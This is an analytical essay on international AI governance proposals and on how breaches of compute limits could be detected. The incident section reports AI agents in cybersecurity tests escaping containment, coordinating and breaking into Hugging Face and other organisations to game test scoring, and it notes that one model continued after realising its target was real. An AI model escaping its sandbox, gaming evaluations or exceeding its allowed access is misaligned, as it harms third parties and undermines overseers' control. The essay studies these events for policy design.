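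The declaration on Government.nl leaves enforcement to national authorities. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with the safety standards that those authorities set or recognise, under the authorities' oversight. This works only where an authority has standards and the power to apply them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the US government neither signed the declaration nor requires them to get approval before releasing a model. For most of their work, the commitment therefore adds little to what they already choose to do.

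The published versions also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits it. This has little practical effect, since the Dutch copy contains no procedure for governments to check one another's compliance.

Libnanews notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but he expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have failed before.

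The public repository is the best answer to him. If companies publish comparable results, customers, insurers and journalists can see who tested least, and some of them can take their business elsewhere. This pressure costs governments nothing and needs no treaty. As with an incident registry, though, companies could withhold embarrassing results, in this case by calling them sensitive. Some findings about weapons really are too dangerous to publish. A confidential channel between national evaluators would fill part of that gap.

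### The White House accord

Google and Meta had already signed a different text. On 29 September 2026 their chief executives joined those of Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is one page long. The companies agree to four layers of control:

- monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't break into other systems
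- an internal team that tests whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Its text allows for the measures to become law or regulation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

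The accord is between one government and companies based in its own country, so it creates nothing international. It still matters to the case for a weak body because an administration that rejects binding rules agreed to it, as did two leading developers that stayed out of the Paris declaration. Its auditing requirement also goes further, on paper, than the declaration's cautious wording about outside evaluators.

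The accord's weakness is that each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could pass audits based on very different tests, and an outsider would have no way to compare them. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could adopt the methods that the Paris signatories want to write. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts and are well placed to suggest this. Writing shared testing methods is modest but useful work that an international standards body could do without any power over the companies.

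### Knowledge and access at the UN

The United Nations has a scientific panel to assess evidence and a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss policy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel, which has 40 members from all the UN's regions. It presented its first report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part in the Dialogue, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners.

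The panel's leaders chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This should make its findings harder for a hostile government to dismiss, but it also means the panel can describe a danger without calling for action. The panel itself says the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act, so governments would have to respond to early findings without guidance on how to use them.

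Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The concentration of computing power helps to explain this difference. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth. A government with no frontier laboratory has little conduct of its own to restrain and would gain a lot from access to the technology. If UN members designed an AI body by majority vote, they would probably focus it more on access than on safety.

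Both bodies have short mandates. The panel's lasts three years, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants saw the Geneva meeting as a real opening for developing countries, though some complained that the talks stayed abstract. Neither body has powers that a government would fear, so governments should find it easy to renew them but could also let them lapse without losing much.

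### China's organisation and the two kinds of membership

China wants a separate institution focused on access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements and found two ideas of what an international body is for. Some bodies admit only states that share certain values, which keeps membership small but lets members agree on rules. WAICO would admit any sovereign state, whatever its political system, and its common commitments would be vaguer so that more states could join.

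To place the 15 cases, they scored each founding document on how strongly it emphasised several principles, and combined the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a document stresses sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it stresses rights and safety. Scores for breadth of membership run from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. The score for formal structure adds one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows a selection.

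| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
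| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |

The pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants a body with broad membership to work on frontier safety. No universal body in the sample has a negative score, and the network of safety institutes, which does the most relevant technical work, has the narrowest membership of the 15 bodies. WAICO would be open to everybody. In June 2026 it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had specified who would fund it or how it would make decisions.

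However, the index exaggerates the conflict because it subtracts safety from development. A body that gave heavy weight to both would score the same as one that gave weight to neither. China's plan lists safety and controllability among its principles, alongside sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues also scored WAICO on a founding announcement and compared it with legal texts that states had negotiated, a comparison they acknowledge is uneven. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wrote before any state had signed the agreement, so the final organisation may differ from the one they describe.

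Access and safety can also support each other. A health ministry that learns to use AI through WAICO will need people who can test it, and those people could later report incidents or check a foreign company's claims. But spreading the ability to build frontier systems, rather than just use them, would increase the number of laboratories where something could go wrong. A body that promised access without any rules on conduct would have no way to address that risk.

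### Hassabis's standards body

Most of these arrangements are voluntary and may stay that way. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would begin without powers and gain legal backing once it had proved itself. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, with funding from them and oversight from the US government.

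AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights were public, and would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

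TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion. Amodei prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. The two plans could have much the same result, since a compulsory test also blocks models that fail it. Hassabis's plan would let testers gain experience before their mistakes could keep a safe product off the market. But until the test became compulsory, a company could ignore a bad result or not submit its most worrying model.

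Hassabis's sequence also answers part of the objection from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Companies would join a voluntary test because it requires little of them, and by the time it requires more, leaving would lose them the world's most valuable AI market. But Congress or a regulator would still have to make the test compulsory. Hassabis says this "could quickly follow", but the White House has shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

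The American government can already stop a model. Its June export controls on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to disable that model and a related one worldwide for about two weeks. Anthropic said the talks on restoring them followed no rules or protocol. Under Hassabis's plan, evaluators would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before its release, and a managed process would have dealt with flaws found later. TechCentral points out that the export-control powers would remain, so Washington could still act outside the protocol.

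The plan is also less international than its coverage suggests. Chinese developers would have to submit their models only if they wanted to sell in the United States. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI safer than technical barriers do, and he published the weights of his latest model. People outside the United States could keep using such a model after it failed an American test. Other governments would have to apply the same test in their own markets to close that gap. Many have little reason to, because the proposed board has seats for industry, the US government and the open-source community but none for countries that only buy AI.

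## Whether the danger comes from inside or outside the membership

The four views rest partly on different guesses about where harm will start. A new body should begin with defence if hostile governments and criminals cause most of the harm, and with rules for members if the members' own laboratories do. By December 2026 there had been enough incidents to check these guesses, at least for cyberattacks.

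Whether the danger comes from inside or outside the membership depends on who belongs. Suppose the United States leads a coalition of the kind Amodei proposed, with Britain, France, Spain and Australia as members and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea outside it. Harm can then come from a member's laboratory, from an outsider using a member's model, or from an outsider using a model built outside the coalition.

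### Accidents in members' laboratories

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for help with the test on other companies' systems.

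The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model did the rest.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators were unpaid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas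 OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers.

On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In Wallander and Keohane's terms, the attack was therefore a risk and not a threat, but Hugging Face had no way to know that at first. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own test until 20 July.

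In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. If members had required laboratories to report containment failures, and the rule had covered what the team saw, others might have heard of the problem six weeks before the attack.

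OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, a model had broken into one of three real organisations. One victim lost credentials and had a database with several hundred rows of live data exposed. Another was a security company. A model had put malicious software online, and 15 systems ran it, including one of the company's. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

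Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' values. This is only partly convincing, since one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, realised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on. A newer model stopped when it realised the same thing.

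Many proposals for international rules rely on independent evaluators, but in this case the weak point was the test environment of an evaluator, Irregular. Containment rules that bound only the laboratories would not have covered it, which matters for the design of a mandate.

Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing, The Straits Times reported. In a smaller case involving a foreign government, an OpenAI agent got past controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). There was no sign that it had found patient records. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists the case among several from training or evaluation, including one in which an agent altered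 someone else's database.

Although the Medicare case did little damage, it is the clearest example of one coalition member's laboratory harming another member. National law can deal with some accidents. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and misleading the public, as Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports. OpenAI rejects the accusations. But Australia has little say over how an American company contains its tests, and agreed rules among members would give it more.

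### Outsiders who use members' models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models in an espionage campaign. Tom's Hardware describes it as the first AI-powered malware attack that Anthropic claimed to have foiled. Anthropic was well placed to notice the campaign because every request to a model used over the internet goes to whoever runs it. Google has also shut down repeated attempts to misuse its Gemini models. State-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now rely on language models to research their targets, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

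Some outsiders steal access to the models instead of opening accounts. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises a November report from Google's threat analysts and its incident-response unit, Mandiant. In several cases that year, criminals broke into a company's cloud account and used its access to AI models. The worst theft ran up $1 million in charges before anyone stopped it. Underground shops then resell the access, so a customer banned by a laboratory can buy access again.

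An attack on the AI company Perplexity in October and November 2026 had a similar aim. The attackers wanted credentials that would let them run two of the latest frontier models. An AI agent working almost entirely on its own probed the company's systems for two weeks, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says the agent got nothing, but related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials from two other companies (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*, 2026). The attackers already had a model good enough to run the campaign, but evidently still thought it was worth stealing access to the best ones.

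A promise of mutual defence would do little about any of this until the damage was done. Measures to prevent the damage would apply to the members' own companies. Laboratories could check who their customers are, watch for misuse and warn one another about it, and cloud companies could guard credentials better. Such rules would combine defending against outside threats with policing members' conduct, as export controls do.

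### Outsiders' own models

Members can't cut off an attacker who runs a model on his own computers, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The danger from such attackers depends on how good the available models are. The best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in July 2026 compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older American ones.

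AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released.

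The simulated networks had no defenders, so a model that succeeded on them might still fail against a well-guarded target. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The estimate covers only cyber skills, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar general gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

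AISI also declined to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that made an unusually large jump in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November. A joint test with AISI's American counterpart suggests that this jump may be harder to copy. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

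The lag may understate the danger in one respect, because weaker models are cheap to run. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts won't get him past a step the model can't do, but he could use them on many poorly defended targets.

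Attackers seem to work roughly this way. Google found a server with software that compared popular web applications before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. Google had never before seen attackers run the whole process without a human. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google also found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* adds that attackers had used CAIRN, the tool behind the Perplexity attack, against American aerospace targets.

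CAIRN directs a separate model, so its use doesn't reveal whose model an attacker had. The server that Google found was connected to several frontier models as well as to models that run locally. In attacks like these, outside observers often can't tell whether the model was a member's or an outsider's own.

### The cases compared

The table matches each case with the kind of mandate whose rules would have applied to it, though those rules might not have prevented the harm.

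| Case | Date | Scale and victim | Who disclosed it | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members' laboratories** | | | | |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | About 700 agents; code run on 41 servers | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Inward: containment and incident reporting |
| Anthropic's models break out during tests | From April 2026 | Six test runs; three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | Inward, if it also binds outside evaluators |
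| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | Reported September 2026 | Non-public files of an Australian public service | In the press, The Hacker News | Inward: containment, and a duty to warn other members |
| **Outsiders using members' models** | | | | |
| Espionage campaign | Reported November 2025 | Anthropic claimed to have foiled it | Anthropic | Both: misuse monitoring by members, and shared defence |
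| Theft of access to AI models | 2026 | Up to $1 million in charges per case | Google and Mandiant, November 2026 | Both: security duties for members, and joint police work |
| **Outsiders' own models** | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Tested by July 2026 | No victim; a lag of 4–7 months | AISI | Outward: threat research, defence and chip controls |

The break-ins that investigators have described in most detail fall under a mandate to police members' conduct. A coalition that only defended its members from outsiders would have had no rule against any of the three laboratory accidents. This is a bigger problem for the partnership that Zelikow and colleagues proposed than for Amodei's coalition, which would also coordinate safety rules.

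Whether the danger in each case comes from inside or outside depends on who the members are. If China joined, the companies behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek would be inside the membership, and the body could make rules for them. The launch signatories of the Stubb and Støre call include Australia but not the United States, so for them the danger in the Medicare case came from outside. Yet they did not respond by proposing a defence pact. When the danger comes from companies in a friendly country, a government would presumably rather restrain the companies than prepare to fight them.

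### What the record leaves out

People learn about laboratory accidents largely because companies choose to disclose them, so the number of incidents in each group does not show that laboratories are more dangerous than hostile states. Anthropic might never have found its three cases if it had not gone looking after OpenAI's announcement. Chinese laboratories may have had as many accidents as American ones, or more, without announcing them.

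The security firm Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, but its list can't show whether the danger comes mainly from inside or outside the membership either, because it includes only harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend and so excludes deliberate attacks. The list does show how little companies reveal. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12 per cent of the disclosures named the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the cause. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, so much of what happened in autumn 2026 may not be public yet.

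Other cases are hard to classify as internal or external. In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described a Spanish investigation into an AI agent that had allegedly found a security flaw and reached personal data. The following month, the analytics company Chainalysis said an outsider had used AI agents to break into its internal systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* reports that the intruder obtained customers' names and email addresses, but doesn't identify the model. Better monitoring by a member's laboratory might have helped if the model was American, but would have been useless if it was an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine.

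Commercial interests also affect what reaches the public. Google sells protection against the AI attacks it reports on, and Perplexity credits its own agent product with raising the first alarm. Both companies therefore have a reason to publicise attacks by outsiders, though this does not make their reports false. A laboratory also has a reason to play down its own accidents.

At least two of the three victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing, even though the models used basic techniques and made no particular effort at secrecy. A skilled intelligence service would be harder to spot, and spies have the strongest reason to stay hidden. According to iAfrica, Google said in a follow-up to its November 2025 findings that it had not seen advanced state-backed groups attack frontier models directly, although companies and researchers often tried to copy its models through their outputs. This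 is some evidence that such attacks were rare at the time, but Google may have missed some.

Even a complete list of peacetime incidents would be weak evidence about war. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. A government at war would choose targets to cause damage, perhaps power stations and hospitals, and might attack many on the same day. It could also hold back its best methods until then. A year without such an attack therefore doesn't show that collective defence is unnecessary, but supporters of a defensive coalition also can't cite the incidents of 2026 as proof that one is coming.

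The accidents provide some evidence of what an enemy could do. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It also warns in its technical report that attackers may begin to use cooperating groups of agents deliberately. A hostile state could instruct its agents to cooperate, rather than wait for them to do so unprompted, and could choose their targets. So the Hugging Face case, the best argument for rules on members' conduct, also supports preparing for attacks from outside.

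New abilities and the accidents they cause appear first in American laboratories, which are inside this coalition. Outsiders get the same abilities later, so the early record will always make the danger look more internal than it turns out to be. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to the models used in July 2026, outsiders would have similar ones between November 2026 and February 2027. Kimi K3's results suggest the lag might be longer, but even a year is short compared with the time governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

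A coalition could use those months to fix the weaknesses its own newest models had found. To do this, its laboratories would have to tell the other members what those models can do, including models they never plan to release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not planned for release, so a rule requiring testing and reporting only before release would not have applied to it.

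## Whether breaches can be detected

A laboratory that never plans to release a model has little reason to tell anyone about it. Inspectors with an inward-facing mandate would still have to find out about it. They would also need to know how much computation each training run uses, whether laboratories ran the safety tests they reported, and how well laboratories guard their models against theft. Members would have agreed to this in advance, so inspectors could at least ask for records and visit sites.

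An outward-facing coalition has to detect smuggled chips, stolen models and hostile use in countries that have not agreed to inspections. Smuggled chips are the easiest to trace because they pass through customs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites research that used ordinary trade data to identify the countries through which chips reach forbidden buyers. A stolen model is harder to trace, since the only evidence may be in the victim's logs. Hostile use is hardest to detect when attackers run the model themselves.

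For the rest, members depend on their intelligence agencies, which can greatly help an international body. The IAEA used satellite images and documents from its members when it investigated Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. But agencies are reluctant to share what they know, because a report can expose the spy or the intercepted phone line behind it. Even the MIRI agreement, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, only encourages its members to help find dangerous AI work in non-member countries.

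### How small a breach inspectors must find

The MIRI agreement gives the most detailed account of what inspectors would have to catch. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, requires approval for runs above 10²², and sets a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. It also bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that existed when the agreement began. Dozens of these models already exceed the 10²⁴ limit, and anyone can download many of them.

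Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a legal, undeclared cluster could therefore evade the approval rule, but would have to run the cluster for far longer to break the ban.

A larger hidden cluster would break it much sooner. The table scales up their calculation and adds a ceiling of 10²⁶, close to the thresholds in several other proposals. It assumes that larger clusters use their chips as efficiently as small ones.

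| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Power | What an observer outside might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with a very large power supply | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

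MIRI's cautious ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP makes cheating much harder to detect than a ceiling of 10²⁶ would. To enforce the higher ceiling, inspectors mainly have to find sites with 10,000 chips or more, but to enforce MIRI's, they have to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting works best for chips not yet made, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre. Few companies are involved in production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that this tracking would already be technically sufficient, because governments could halt production if it failed. They don't discuss the legal and commercial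 obstacles to halting production, which would be enormous.

Under the MIRI agreement, members would register their chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a government could not report chips as scrap and keep using them.

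The chips already in the world are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch, which looked only for large data centres, found those holding about 15 per cent of the chips.

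Ansari, a computer scientist who rated 20 ways of checking or controlling AI hardware, thinks building a chip registry would take some engineering but no new science, though it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

### Satellite images and power records

A data centre's cooling equipment can make it recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, but one with 1,000 can use the kind of equipment found on hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

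A government could also try to hide the cooling under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether surveillance could find such a site. It is also unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. At 10 megawatts, there are fairly few sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, and investigators would also have to consider smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 megawatts, a secret site would be among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use, and Ansari found no published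 estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Satellites and power records can already reveal large sites. A coalition defending against outside threats could use satellites to monitor a hostile state without anyone's permission. Using power records requires the electricity company's help, and a government running a secret project could order the company to lie.

### Inspectors on site

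Physical inspection also needs no new technology, and it reveals far more than outside observation. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations began. They would examine the code and data to check that the run used only approved methods. Afterwards, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would help show whether the chips were doing what their owner had declared, and inspectors could have some jobs rerun to compare the results. If doubts remained, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

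The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, says that researchers can't yet reliably verify the inner workings of frontier systems. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory ran an agreed test and applied the safeguards it promised, but could not certify that the model was safe. Similarly, an auditor can check who has access to a model this month, but a disloyal employee could still compromise its security next month.

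Routine visits cover only declared sites. For suspected secret sites, the MIRI agreement adds challenge inspections, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

The draft has a serious flaw in its rule for challenge inspections, which need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, and most of the world's AI chips are in those two countries. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up to the MIRI agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no state has ever used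 the procedure. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would be better than requiring approval from a council on which the accused state has a vote.

### Mechanisms built into hardware

Reliable monitoring built into chips would make many of these visits unnecessary. The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location using signal delays, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it used to track chips. Ansari considers it close to ready, and cites an estimate that the several dozen servers it needs would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would help against smuggling, but it would not detect a forbidden model being trained on chips in a permitted country.

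Measuring what a chip does is much further off. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could probably alter them. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers began in early 2027, inspectors could start relying on such meters sometime between 2032 and 2035. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the wait by fitting devices to existing chips, which they think could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

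Experts disagree about whether any of this would withstand a determined government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari argues that the devices don't have to be impossible to break, as long as breaking them leaves a mark an inspector can find. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it seals containers. This makes the task easier, but somebody still has to visit and check the seals.

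Some researchers would monitor the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world rather than the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device there that would record a fingerprint of all the traffic, so that inspectors could later check the owner's account of what the chips had done. The device is still a design, and inspectors would need other tools to judge from its records whether the work had broken a rule.

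### Reports by staff

People who work on a secret project know its purpose, which satellite images can't show. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, and his first suggestion for finding secret projects is a safe channel for whistleblowers. He would encourage them with rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI agreement provides asylum for informants and their families and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. It doesn't offer money, since other members might see a reward as a bribe to betray one's country.

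Governments could set up such channels immediately, but they would work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who reports a hidden training run risks their career, while one at a secret military site in an authoritarian state risks much more and may have no safe way to make contact. A lack of reports from a closed country is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening there.

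Research bans depend heavily on informants because the research can require so little equipment. Scher cites a study of the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the new methods behind them took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Bigger experiments would be easier to notice, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers limited to small clusters would progress more slowly.

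They are also few, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors could interview them, or be stationed permanently in the riskiest laboratories, as American inspectors have been at nuclear power plants since 1978. But Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research. A project run mostly by machines would have fewer employees to interview and fewer who might talk.

### How the checks add up

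None of these methods is reliable on its own against a government that hides its work, so most proposals combine several. Suppose a member runs a secret project, and satellite images, power records, chip accounts and staff reports each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. The project escapes any one check with probability 0.7. If the checks are independent, it escapes all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore

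1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

or about 76 per cent.

The checks will often not be independent, because one method of hiding can defeat several of them. A government might divide its chips among a hundred small sites in ordinary buildings. Satellite images would show nothing strange, and each building's electricity bill would look normal. If those two checks have no chance of success, the chance that at least one check succeeds falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. Small sites also employ fewer people. If that cuts the chance of a report by staff to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent.

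Dividing a project used to be very difficult because training needs fast connections between chips, but it is getting easier. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the MIRI agreement would restrict research into such methods because they make projects easier to divide.

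Checks can have a good record of catching secret projects and still all miss the same ones. For example, half of all secret projects might be careless, and the other half hidden in a way that defeats every check. If four checks each independently catch 60 per cent of the careless projects, each catches 30 per cent of all projects, but together they catch only 49 per cent. A body in that position would gain more from a new check that works differently than from sharper satellite images.

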